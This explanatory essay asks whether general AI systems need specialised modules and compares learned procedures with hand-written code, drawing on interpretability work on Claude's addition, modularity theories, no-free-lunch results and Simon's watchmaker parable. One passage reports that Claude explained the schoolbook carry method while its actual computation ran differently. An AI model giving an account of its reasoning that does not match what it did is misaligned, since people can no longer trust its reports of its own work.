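# Specialised modules in general AI, and learned procedures compared with hand-written code

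## The three questions and the terms they need

A general AI system performs well across many unrelated kinds of task, including some that nobody built it for. How it does any one of them well is a separate question. Adding two numbers, such as 36 and 59, is a convenient first example because very different things can do it.

A child who has just learned to count can add 36 to 59 by counting up from 59 by ones and keeping a tally on her fingers. She needs only the number sequence and a way to keep the tally, but the method takes 36 steps, and losing count at any of them makes the answer wrong.

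An adult who has added for years doesn't count to find a sum. She remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and may get to 95 before she notices she has done any of these steps.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chat assistants, reaches the answer differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the company followed this sum through one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. As far as their tools could follow the computation, it ran along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out the last digit exactly. The two results together gave 95.

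A computer's processor holds the two numbers in binary, as 100100 and 111011. A single add instruction sends them through a fixed circuit that adds the digits column by column and carries a 1 whenever a column overflows. Here only the leftmost column overflows, and the result is 1011111, which is 95. Engineers designed the whole circuit, so none of it was learned from practice or examples.

Three questions come out of the comparison.

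Does a general system need specialised parts, or modules? A module does one kind of processing, and an engineer could change it with little effect on the rest of the system. The processor's adder is plainly a module. Nobody built an adder for sums like this one into Claude, yet something in Claude adds them. Training may have formed a part that does arithmetic and little else, or the work may be spread over machinery that also handles French grammar. A designer could also leave arithmetic out of the system and let it call a calculator.

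When is a learned procedure better than an explicit program, and when is it worse? A learned procedure is a way of doing a task that a network acquires through training. An explicit program is a procedure that a person or an AI system writes in a programming language. Any programmer can write one for addition, but it is much less obvious how to write one that detects sarcasm. "Better" can mean right more often, including on numbers longer than any in the training examples, or it can mean needing less computation, and a procedure can be better in one way but not the other.

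What can we learn about either from human practice? The counting child may become the quick adult through practice, moving from a slow procedure that she could recite to a fast one that hardly needs her attention. We could read this change as a program turning into a learned procedure, or as a module forming. Whether either reading is right depends on what practice does to a skill.

People have been raising these questions together for some time. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether a generalist might perform very poorly compared with a specialist. It mentions two ways round the problem: connecting many specialists into a network, or building something very good at writing sub-programs for particular jobs. A commenter suggested that in humans, the closest thing to a general module might be one for acquiring skills, which would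 produce more specialised modules in response to practice and instruction.

### Networks, tokens and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and a large collection of adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters, settles which output goes with which input. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that introduces the field to mathematicians, puts the largest networks at trillions of weights. The function consists of simple layers, each working on the output of the one before. A basic layer computes

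σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a grid of weights, b is a further list of weights, and σ is some fixed simple operation on each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. One row of that grid makes one neuron. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by its own weight, adds up the products and its entry in b, and applies σ.

A neuron with two inputs, two weights of 1 and b set to 0 would add 36 and 59. This doesn't help a language model, because it receives text rather than the two quantities. The text is split into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks, and "36" is an entry in the model's vocabulary, much as "carrot" is. The network does billions of additions and multiplications for every token, but none of them has to be 36 plus 59. It has to produce the right symbol after the equals sign, and it can use any internal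 computation that does so.

Training finds the weights. For a language model the raw material is text, and the job is to predict the next token. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss measures how badly it did: the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that really came next. Suppose the text reads "36 + 59 = 95" and that "95" is a single token. A network that gave "95" a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7 there; had it given one in a hundred, the loss would be about 4.6. Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

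w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(w) for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. Chat systems get further training in following instructions. The weights stop changing when a developer deploys the model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle a sequence differently from the plain stack of layers above. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and keeps a running list at every position in the text. Two kinds of layer read and update these lists. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical study behind Anthropic's account of the sum, explains that attention layers move information between positions, while layers of neurons, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process information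 within each position. For the sum, attention has to bring information about "36" and "59" to the position of the equals sign, where later layers can combine it. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

A forward pass is one trip from the input through all the layers to those probabilities. Each pass produces one new token, which the system adds to the text before running the next pass, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes.

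*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. The model writes these steps out, token by token, before its answer, and in each pass it can use what it wrote in earlier ones. A model that has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" therefore doesn't have to work out the whole sum in a single pass.

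### What a forward pass costs

The FLOP, or floating-point operation, is the unit for counting a network's computation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which computers use for quantities with fractional parts. As a rule of thumb, a language model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

*CWM* (2025), a report on an openly released language model, explains the factor of 2 in its appendix. A neuron multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and so requires about two million FLOP. Across all layers, processing one token takes twice as many FLOP as there are weights.

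The rule leaves something out, namely the work of comparing each position with the ones before it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the fuller estimate for a forward pass, per token:

C ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (width)

N is the number of weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, and width is the length of the running list at each position. With the usual proportions, N is about 12 × layers × width², so a model 48 layers deep and 1,600 wide has about 1.47 billion weights. Its first term comes to 2.9 billion FLOP per token. The second adds about 0.16 billion, or 5 per cent, at the context of 1,024 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, and they dropped it from their estimates of training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3,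 also leaves out attention because it is small, putting it at under 10 per cent of the total for most of the models it covers.

The 2-FLOP rule works well only for short texts because it omits the second term, which grows with the context. The two terms are equal when the context is twelve times the model's width, which is 19,200 tokens for the model just described. For long documents, the rule therefore gives only a lower bound, which can be well below the actual compute.

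"Active" matters because some networks use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the weights in the others are not used for that token. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, uses about 20 billion FLOP per token, the same as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters.

Training takes more computation per token because, after the forward pass, a backward pass through the network calculates how each weight affected the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, still starts from the same factors of 2 and 6.

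The rule does not depend on how hard the next token is to predict. At a given context length, our model with 10 billion active parameters uses 20 billion FLOP for the token that completes "once upon a" and the same amount for the token that completes 36 + 59, a sum the processor computes with one instruction.

### The learning algorithm and the learned procedure

Drexler (2019) distinguishes learning from competence in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and we will need this distinction throughout. He starts with what people mean when they call someone intelligent. They call a child intelligent for how well she learns, though she can't yet do much, and an expert intelligent for what she can do, whether or not she is still learning. Drexler imagines an expert whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. She could still solve hard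 problems brilliantly, and we would still call her intelligent.

In people, learning a skill and using it are hard to separate, since using a skill also changes it. Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate them, and each released version can be fixed software that performs without learning. A person gathers experience one episode at a time, while a training process can pool the experience of many copies running in parallel. Other systems can then acquire the resulting skill by download, whereas a person would need instruction and study. Drexler adds that trained systems typically do not contain the algorithm that trained them.

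For the sum, gradient descent is the learning algorithm. It fits on one line, which doesn't mention digits, carrying or numbers ending in 5. The learned procedure is what the trained weights do when given "36 + 59 =". In Claude's case, that included one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit, neither of which an engineer had specified. A simple learning algorithm can produce complicated procedures. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to biology, where the basic principles of evolution are straightforward but the organisms it produces are extremely intricate.

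The learned procedure can also differ from the method in the training text. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic inside a forward pass without that guidance.

Much of the dispute over specialised parts comes from people talking about different things. Someone who says one general mechanism is enough may mean the learning algorithm, while someone who insists on specialised parts may mean what that algorithm produces in the weights. Both could be right about the same network. They really disagree if one of them claims that a designer must build in certain parts before learning starts, or that training will never form them unaided.

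The contrast between learned and written procedures needs the same care, because both involve hand-written code. People wrote the programs that carry out gradient descent and multiply the weight matrices in a forward pass, but nobody wrote the method of addition that those weights encode. A comparison of learned procedures with explicit programs therefore concerns the procedure that does the task, not the underlying software.

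## What counts as a specialised module

People can agree that the adder in a processor is a module even if they disagree about why. An engineer might say that she can redesign it without touching the rest of the chip. A psychologist might say that it accepts only binary numbers, and that no other part of the machine can interfere with how it carries a 1. A part of a brain or a trained network may have one of these properties and lack the others, so it matters which of them makes something a module. Researchers have given three main answers.

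### Strong links inside, weak links outside

The oldest of the three comes from Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI programs. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He wanted a property that a molecule, a firm and a living body could share.

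His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two equal cubicles. The cubicles start at 10 and 20 degrees in one room and at 24 and 30 in the other. Within a few hours the first room settles near 15 degrees and the second near 27. Over the next few days both drift towards 21.

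In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist. In the long run, only the other room's average temperature affects it. After the first few hours, we could remove all but one thermometer from each room and lose almost no information.

Simon describes this with a table of coefficients, r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large coefficients all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside them is smaller than some small number ε. Whoever studies the system chooses ε, and that choice determines what the parts are. If ε is just below the strength of the bonds within a molecule, the parts of a chemical system are its molecules. If ε is much lower, clumps of weakly attached molecules would count as single parts.

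The definition excludes systems in which everything affects everything else about equally, which Simon thought rare in nature. A module can be spread out in space, because, as he points out, nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. The definition also doesn't depend on what a part does, so two identical rooms are both modules in Simon's sense even though neither is specialised.

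Simon's definition does not fit shared parts well. Most industries in an economy deal heavily with only a few others, but the consumption sector has strong links to nearly all of them, and Simon had to loosen the definition to include it. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about his theory, describes the same difficulty in politics. Labour unions and business lobbies influence the state without being contained in it, and a lobby may be shaping a healthcare system's strategy at the same time.

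### Closed to outside information

The philosopher Jerry Fodor began the modern debate about modules in psychology with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He had perception and language in mind, and he listed nine features that he thought typical of modules. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban go through the list in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), a review of that debate. They write that a typical Fodorian module works fast and outside consciousness, runs whether or not we want it to, gives simple outputs, occupies a fixed place in the brain and breaks down in characteristic ways.

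The two features that matter most are domain specificity and encapsulation. A domain-specific module works only on a certain class of information, and an encapsulated module is not influenced by anything else the system knows. Barrett and Kurzban suggest thinking of a module as a pipe, where domain specificity restricts what can enter at the end and encapsulation keeps the walls from leaking.

Disgust is a good example of encapsulation. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues offered people fudge in the shape of faeces, and they were reluctant to eat it even though they knew it was fudge. Critics answered that most of them would have eaten it for a small sum, so the knowledge must have been affecting their disgust. Barrett and Kurzban draw the opposite conclusion, because nobody would have needed paying if knowing it was fudge had removed the disgust.

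Fodor meant the list as a guide rather than a strict test, and wrote that a system could be modular "to some interesting extent". He later treated encapsulation as the most essential feature. On that view, most reasoning falls outside modules. Someone trying to explain a strange noise in the house, for example, may draw on anything she knows, including the weather and her cat's habits.

Even perception doesn't fit the idea of encapsulation perfectly. In the McGurk effect, people who hear one speech sound while watching a mouth form another report a sound different from the one played, so vision affects what they hear. A defender of encapsulation could plausibly say that the speech module takes lip movements as one of its inputs, but then encapsulation depends on what we choose to call an input. Barrett and Kurzban conclude that no mechanism is encapsulated absolutely, and that it can only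 be closed to some kinds of information and open to others.

### Specialised for a form of information

Barrett and Kurzban propose defining a module by its functional specialisation, meaning that it performs particular operations on information of a particular form. Researchers would then find out case by case whether a module is fast, automatic or encapsulated. Barrett and Kurzban compare modules with organs. Skin, the liver and the eyes are all specialised, but nobody could write a list of features that covers all of them.

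The definition lets in mechanisms that Fodor's would keep out. A module may have access to a great deal of information and still process it in a narrow way, as an internet search engine does. It may also do without anything to direct its inputs to it. Fodor had objected that if one module handles triangles and another handles squares, something must first look at both in order to sort them, and that something is general. Barrett's answer is that enzymes manage without a sorter. They float in a common pool, and each binds only to the molecules that fit it. (Engineers have used both designs. A mixture of experts does have a sorter, the router, which reads every token.)

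Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applied the definition to machines when discussing AI systems that might design new modules for themselves. He stresses that a module does not have to be genetically fixed or located in one place. However, Barrett and Kurzban use "function" in the evolutionary sense, meaning the effect for which natural selection kept a mechanism. Read literally, that excludes the processor's adder and everything that gradient descent produces. For machines, "function" has to mean what the engineer designed the part to do or what lowered the loss in training.

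The definition excludes very little, which is the main complaint against it. No mechanism can process every kind of information in every way, so every mechanism has some input format and could count as specialised. Barrett and Kurzban more or less accept this. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular, and they would rather ask which inputs it takes and what it does with them. They deny that this makes the concept empty, because a claim about inputs leads to predictions. If information is supposed to enter a computation, it should change the result.

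Even so, we sometimes want to know how modular something is. The anthropologist Dan Sperber separates two questions of degree in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001). The first is how far a specialised ability rests on its own mechanism rather than on a general ability put to a particular use. The second is how large the ability's domain is. The open question of whether Claude has a part for addition is of the first kind.

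The definition we started with combines two of these ideas, so it is stricter than either alone. "One kind of processing" is functional specialisation, and "little effect on the rest" is close to near-decomposability.

### Three tests

One way to look for modules is to see which abilities a system loses when part of it is damaged. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but can still recognise objects. That alone doesn't show that faces have a module, because recognising faces may be harder and so suffer first from any damage. The case is much stronger if other patients show the reverse. Suppose damage in one place cuts face recognition from 95 to 40 per cent and leaves object recognition at 93, while damage somewhere else cuts object recognition to 40 and leaves face recognition at 93. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and a difference in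 difficulty can't easily explain it. Researchers can look for the same pattern in an artificial network by ablation, which means disabling or replacing parts and measuring which abilities suffer.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that there are two separate modules. Every neuron in a strip could help recognise both faces and objects, with the balance shifting smoothly from faces at the left end to objects at the right. Damage to the left end would then mostly hurt face recognition, and damage to the right end would mostly hurt object recognition, even though no boundary divides the strip into two modules.

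Another test ignores what the system does and looks only at its connections. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, argues that neither domain specificity nor functional specialisation has helped research along, and recommends the methods of network science instead. The best-known measure there is the modularity score Q, which the physicist Mark Newman developed. We divide the nodes of a network into groups and compute

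Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

with one term for each group. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links inside the group, and d is the total number of link-ends attached to the group's nodes. L/m is therefore the share of all links that fall inside the group. The squared term is the share we would expect there if somebody rewired the network at random while leaving each node with as many links as before.

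For example, a network might have six nodes, A to F. Links join A, B and C in one triangle and D, E and F in another, and a seventh link joins C to D. If each triangle is a group, L is 3 for each. The nodes of a triangle have two, two and three link-ends, so d is 7. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36.

Other groupings score lower. Moving C into the group with D, E and F lowers Q to about 0.12. Putting all six nodes into one group makes Q exactly zero, because every link would fall inside the group even after random rewiring. If every node were linked to every other, the division into two threes would score −0.1, and no division would score above zero. Links can also have different strengths, so we could compute Q for Simon's building from its heat-flow coefficients.

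We can also ask how many different tasks use the same part. A part that is active only for sums looks specialised for sums, but one that is also active for songs and spelling doesn't. Activity is weaker evidence than the effects of damage, because a part may be active during a task that would go just as well without it.

These tests can disagree about the same system. If our six-node network does both addition and multiplication, with A, B and C reading the digits from a page and D, E and F working out the answers, it has two modules as measured by Q. But someone who damages the network and tests it on the two tasks would find none, because damage to either triangle ruins both.

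The opposite can happen in the network where every node is linked to every other, which has no separate modules as measured by Q. Suppose sound enters only at A and light only at F. Destroying A then prevents the network from doing any task that depends on sound but spares those that depend on light, and destroying F does the reverse, which is a textbook double dissociation.

### Modules for tasks and modules for sub-tasks

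The tester found no modules in the two triangles because they had chosen the wrong tasks. In that network, reading digits and working out answers are separate jobs, but addition and multiplication are not. Arguments about minds and machines have the same problem.

In October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) reopened an old dispute between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly a single AI system could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky was responding to a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Hanson replied that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that one more simple tool was not much evidence of anything. In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that humans never evolved separate modules for physics, chemistry or computer science.

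Another reader agreed but thought it irrelevant. A toolbox holds a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, rather than one device for making wardrobes and another for making chests of drawers. Each tool does a narrow job that is useful for many pieces of furniture, and building a wardrobe takes several of them. The toolbox is general because its tools together cover most of what furniture requires.

Losing the saw from a toolbox makes it harder to build both wardrobes and bookshelves. Comparing whole pieces of furniture would therefore reveal no specialised tools, while comparing cutting with drilling would reveal them clearly. Similarly, evidence that people have no module for chess, or that a language model has none for tax law, does little to settle whether either has specialised parts. To find out, we would have to guess the sub-tasks correctly, because we have no list of them for a brain or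 a trained network.

The toolbox analogy also makes modularity look easier than it is. Tools in a box don't interact, whereas parts of a network may develop together and come to depend on each other's quirks. Those parts can still have specialised functions, but they may interact too much for the network to be nearly decomposable.

### Hard cases

Modus ponens is the rule of logic that lets us infer "the street is wet" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained". It works equally well for rain, tax or chemistry. Fodor and Sperber, who disagree about much else, would both call a mechanism general if it applied the rule to statements on any subject. Barrett and Kurzban call such a mechanism specialised, because it accepts only statements in if-then form. It cannot use a photograph of a wet street until some other part has turned the photograph into a sentence.

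Fodor and Sperber classify modus ponens by the subjects it applies to, while Barrett and Kurzban classify it by the form of input it accepts, so neither side is mistaken. A processor's adder is also general in subject but specialised in form, since it can add prices, temperatures or votes as long as they are represented as binary numbers.

People don't treat if-then rules purely by form. In experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, people chose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if you have worked for 15 years, you receive a pension". Those who had read the story from a worker's side tended to look for employers who withheld a pension that someone had earned, while those who had read it from the employer's side looked for workers with a pension they hadn't earned. The rule was the same for both groups, so a device that checked only if-then form would have chosen the same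 cards for each. Some psychologists take such results as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats, but this claim is very controversial.

A calculator that a language model calls passes almost every test for a specialised module. The model sends it a short expression and gets back a number, so the two are very weakly linked. Nothing the model has learned about arithmetic can alter the result. Disconnecting the calculator makes the model worse at long multiplication but doesn't affect its French. The calculator fails only Fodor's condition that a module should run whether or not anyone wants it to, because it runs only when called.

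Whether the calculator is part of the system depends on what is being assessed. Someone studying the trained weights would treat it as external equipment, while someone judging the whole product would treat it as a module like any other. In both cases, the model must still recognise when a sum is needed and copy the numbers correctly, because the calculator can't help with either.

A brain region that takes part in many tasks is harder to classify. Broca's area, long known for its role in speech, is also active in tasks that involve hand actions. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has collected evidence that such sharing is normal in the brain. He calls it neural reuse, because evolution and learning tend to adapt existing circuits to new tasks instead of creating new circuits.

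Broca's area is used for hand movements as well as speech, which counts against calling it a module for language. It is still specialised if it performs one operation that both need, such as putting steps in order. But with enough ingenuity, we could find some vague operation that any set of tasks has in common. The description becomes a real claim only when it predicts something new, for instance that damage to the area will also impair a task that nobody has yet connected with it.

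Barrett and Kurzban expect modules to be reused a good deal. They use Sperber's distinction between a module's proper domain, the inputs natural selection shaped it to process, and its actual domain, all the inputs that meet its input conditions. On this account, driving may use systems that evolved for avoiding collisions, and reading may use systems for identifying objects. The philosopher John Zerilli argues that the only modules likely to be compatible with the evidence for reuse are about the size of cortical columns, which are small groups of neurons. The brain may therefore have modules, but ones far too small to match the abilities psychologists name, such as language.

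### Built-in, learned and external modules

Modules also differ in where they come from. A built-in module, such as the adder in a processor, is one that a designer or evolution put in place before any learning. A learned module forms inside the system through training or practice, and any part of Claude that does sums would be of this kind. An external module is a separate program or model that the system calls, such as a calculator.

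Whether a system has modules is a separate question from how they arose, though people often confuse the two. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on theories of the brain, contrasts two families of views. In the first, most of the brain's machinery is innate, and learning mainly adjusts it and fills it with data. In the second, a general learning system develops most of that machinery. Since a general learning algorithm can produce specialised parts, finding a specialised region in a scan of an adult's brain doesn't show which view is right.

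Many modules are partly innate and partly learned. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that infants have a rough, built-in template that draws their attention to faces, so that they can learn from what they see. Much of an adult's skill with faces would then be learned with the template's help. Barrett and Kurzban object to a strict choice between innate and learned because natural selection acts on the processes by which a brain develops.

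Artificial systems mix the categories too. A language model may call an image-recognition network that is itself trained but external to the language model. In a mixture of experts, engineers choose the number of sub-networks and build in a router, but training determines which tokens go to which sub-network, so any specialisation is learned within built-in partitions. Calling a sub-network an "expert" doesn't show that it has a recognisable speciality, and the only way to find out is to test the trained network.

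## Arguments over whether a general system needs specialised modules

Arguments for specialised modules usually start from one of three claims: good solutions differ between domains, no single method is best at everything, or complicated things are easier to build from stable parts. Opponents think one general learner can manage without such modules if it has enough data and computation.

### Regularities that differ between domains

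To find one name in a randomly ordered list of 1,000, we have to read about 500 names on average. If the list is alphabetical, we can look at the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the name we want, and repeat, which takes at most ten looks. The second method is faster because it uses a regularity in the list, so it doesn't work on a list without one.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued for mental modules. As Sotala summarises their argument, a problem in its general form has infinitely many possible solutions, and a learner will get lost among them unless something predisposes it to process the domain's information in the right way. Sotala adds that many problems in computer science are intractable in general but have efficient algorithms for special cases. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization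 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to planning. Finding a plan takes impractically long in the worst case, but an agent that faces only certain environments and goals can use their structure to avoid that case.

The regularities worth exploiting depend on the domain. A blue cup reflects different light at noon and under a yellow lamp, but it still looks blue because our visual system picks out features that survive a change of lighting. Those features don't help with reading computer code, where the skill lies in recognising that two different-looking programs do the same thing. For example, one program may compute a series of numbers by calling itself repeatedly, while another computes the same series with a loop. Sotala takes both examples from Yudkowsky, who imagined a "codic cortex" that would handle code as the visual cortex handles scenes.

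All this supports the claim that a good solution fits its domain. But a system might learn the domain's regularities for itself, so it doesn't necessarily have to be adapted to the domain before it starts learning.

Tooby and Cosmides have a point about getting lost, because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. After 2, 4, 6 the next number is probably 8, but another formula gives 2, 4, 6, 95, and a learner with no preference between rules could never choose. But one preference, such as a preference for simple rules, can help with number series, grammar and the motion of planets. So a learner needs some predispositions, but the argument doesn't establish that it needs a separate set for every domain.

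### No free lunch

Some people think the "no free lunch" theorems have already settled the matter. These theorems prove that no learning or search method beats the others on average across all possible problems.

A row of three lamps, each on or off, illustrates why. A learner sees the first two lamps and predicts the third. One learner always predicts that the third lamp will match the second, and another always predicts the opposite. Each is right on four of the eight possible rows. No learner can do better, because whatever the state of the first two lamps, two rows remain possible, one with the third lamp on and one with it off, and any prediction is right for only one of them.

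David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search in 1997. Let f be the function whose best value we want to find, a the search algorithm, m the number of different points it has tried, and d the list of values it found there. Then the sum

Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all possible functions f,

is the same for every algorithm a. An algorithm that does better than its rivals on some functions must do worse than they do on others.

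The usual objection is that our world doesn't contain most of those functions. If the three lamps always match, the first learner is always right and the second always wrong, and the theorem doesn't apply because the average is no longer over all eight rows. Black-and-white pictures 100 dots wide and 100 high are another example. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 of them, and nearly all look like television static, which nobody needs a system to handle well. A learner that assumes neighbouring dots tend to match will do well on most photographs, even though it will do badly on most possible pictures.

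Stuart Armstrong, who used the theorems in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* to cast doubt on generalists, conceded this. He called the theorems uninteresting as they stand, because we only need a system that does well in most environments. He worried that some stronger result might hold, so that a generalist would do far worse than a specialist even across realistic problems. That is possible, since the world could be regular enough for a general learner to do well and still varied enough for specialists to do better. But the theorems don't show whether this is so, because they concern the average over all possible problems.

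Goldfeder and colleagues also give a version of the argument that doesn't need the average. A system has finite energy. If it spends all of it on a few tasks, it should do better on them than a system that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, where each task's share falls towards zero. Their example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem.

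The budget argument works if tasks have nothing in common. A system with 100 units to divide equally among ten unrelated tasks has ten units for each. But if all ten tasks have half their requirements in common, the system can learn that half once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. It can also hurt when tasks compete for the same capacity or require opposite changes to the weights, which researchers call negative transfer. Whether breadth reduces performance therefore depends on how much the tasks share, which can only be determined by experiment.

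### Tempus and Hora

In the paper that introduced near-decomposability, Simon illustrated the third claim with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each of their watches has 1,000 parts. The telephone keeps ringing, and whenever a watchmaker stops to answer it, the unfinished assembly falls apart.

Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he has to start again if a phone call interrupts him. Hora first makes groups of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch. That makes 100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself, or 111 assemblies of ten pieces each. When a call interrupts Hora, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

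Hapgood's *Simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016) quotes Simon's formula for the chance that Tempus finishes a watch without interruption. The formula is (1 − p) to the power of 1,000, where p is the chance of a call while a watchmaker is adding any one part. If p is 1 per cent, Tempus succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

The computer scientist Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, works out how many steps each watch takes. Adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average. Each try at the kth part requires the watchmaker to have assembled the k − 1 parts before it, so the expected number of steps is

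S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0,

which works out as

S(k) = (T^k − 1)/p.

For Tempus, k is 1,000 and the answer is 2,316,257 steps. For Hora, k is 10, which gives about 10.6 steps per assembly and 1,174 for all 111. Hora is therefore 1,973 times as fast. Simon's figure was about 4,000. According to Saltzer, Simon multiplied three ratios, one of which measured the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per assembly.

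Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If we lower p to one in a thousand, the formula gives Tempus about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. If the telephone never rings, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110, because he also has to join the groups. Modular construction saves time when builders often lose unfinished work, and otherwise it is slightly wasteful.

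This is a good reason to expect modules in things that evolved, because every intermediate form had to survive, and in things that large teams assemble. It is a weaker reason to expect them in a trained network. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at every step instead of adding one part at a time, and an engineer can stop training, save the weights and resume later without losing progress. The closest equivalent to an interruption that undoes earlier work is that training on a new task can damage what the network learned for an old one. Separate modules might limit that damage.

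Saltzer also lists drawbacks that Simon left out. A hierarchy may need more components, or rule out a function that someone later needs. It can also be very hard to find the right hierarchy among thousands that look equally plausible. This last drawback matters most for AI, because an engineer who divides a mind into the wrong modules may do worse than one who doesn't divide it at all.

### When a specialist beats a generalist

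Armstrong added a small model to his post to show how specialists could outperform generalists. The model scores three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific) from 0 to 100, and a system's power is the product of its three scores. Multiplying favours balanced systems, because one very low score greatly reduces the product. Armstrong chose multiplication in response to a comment from Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, which implied that a being with a glaring weakness would lose to a more rounded one.

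He then supposes that three designs take equal effort to build:

| Design | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

The extreme specialist is more powerful than the generalist, even though the rule for power favours balance. This result depends on the assumption about effort, which lets a system gain ninety points in one ability by giving up five in each of the other two. If effort were the sum of the scores, 30 points of effort could produce either (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000, or (20, 5, 5), with a power of 500, and the generalist would be more powerful.

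One possible reason Armstrong gives for the bargain is that high social intelligence, though perhaps not hard to build, might depend on a delicate balance that improving spatial intelligence would upset. The appeal of specialists in his model also depends largely on the assumption that they don't combine well. In his example, putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one brain yields only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. If they kept their best scores, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

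A commenter objected that people have specialised in hundreds of fields that they did not evolve to work in, such as chemical engineering and programming. The commenter argued that if building a generalist and letting it specialise were a poor way to get a specialist, evolution should have filled those niches first with species of narrow experts. Armstrong answered that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that a small amount of general understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot. He also thought that people owed much of their success to societies that accumulated knowledge over a long time.

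His answer may well be right, but he concedes a lot with it. If a little general ability is enough for creatures that evolved without chemistry to become chemists, then at least some specialists come from general learners. A chemist might still have specialised parts for chemistry, but she would have acquired them through study.

### The brain as one general learner

The universal learning hypothesis extends this idea to nearly the whole mind. According to the hypothesis, evolution supplied a learning system, a reward system, a rough overall layout and a small library of simple circuits, and everything else that matters in an adult's thinking is learned.

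The best-known evidence comes from a ferret study published in *Nature* in 2000. Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerve pathways from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, which are typical of the visual brain. The ferrets could also use the region to see, though not as well as with a normal visual region.

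Some blind people have taught themselves to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. When Thaler and colleagues scanned two such people in 2011, they found that the echoes activated brain regions that sighted people use for vision.

Another argument concerns the size of the human genome, which limits how many different modules can be built into the brain but doesn't rule them out. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to two bits of information, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, or more than 16,000 for every bit, so the genome can't specify each connection separately. It can, however, contain rules for producing them, and a short rule can describe a very specific circuit. For example, an engineer can specify a processor's adder in a few lines and then repeat it a million times.

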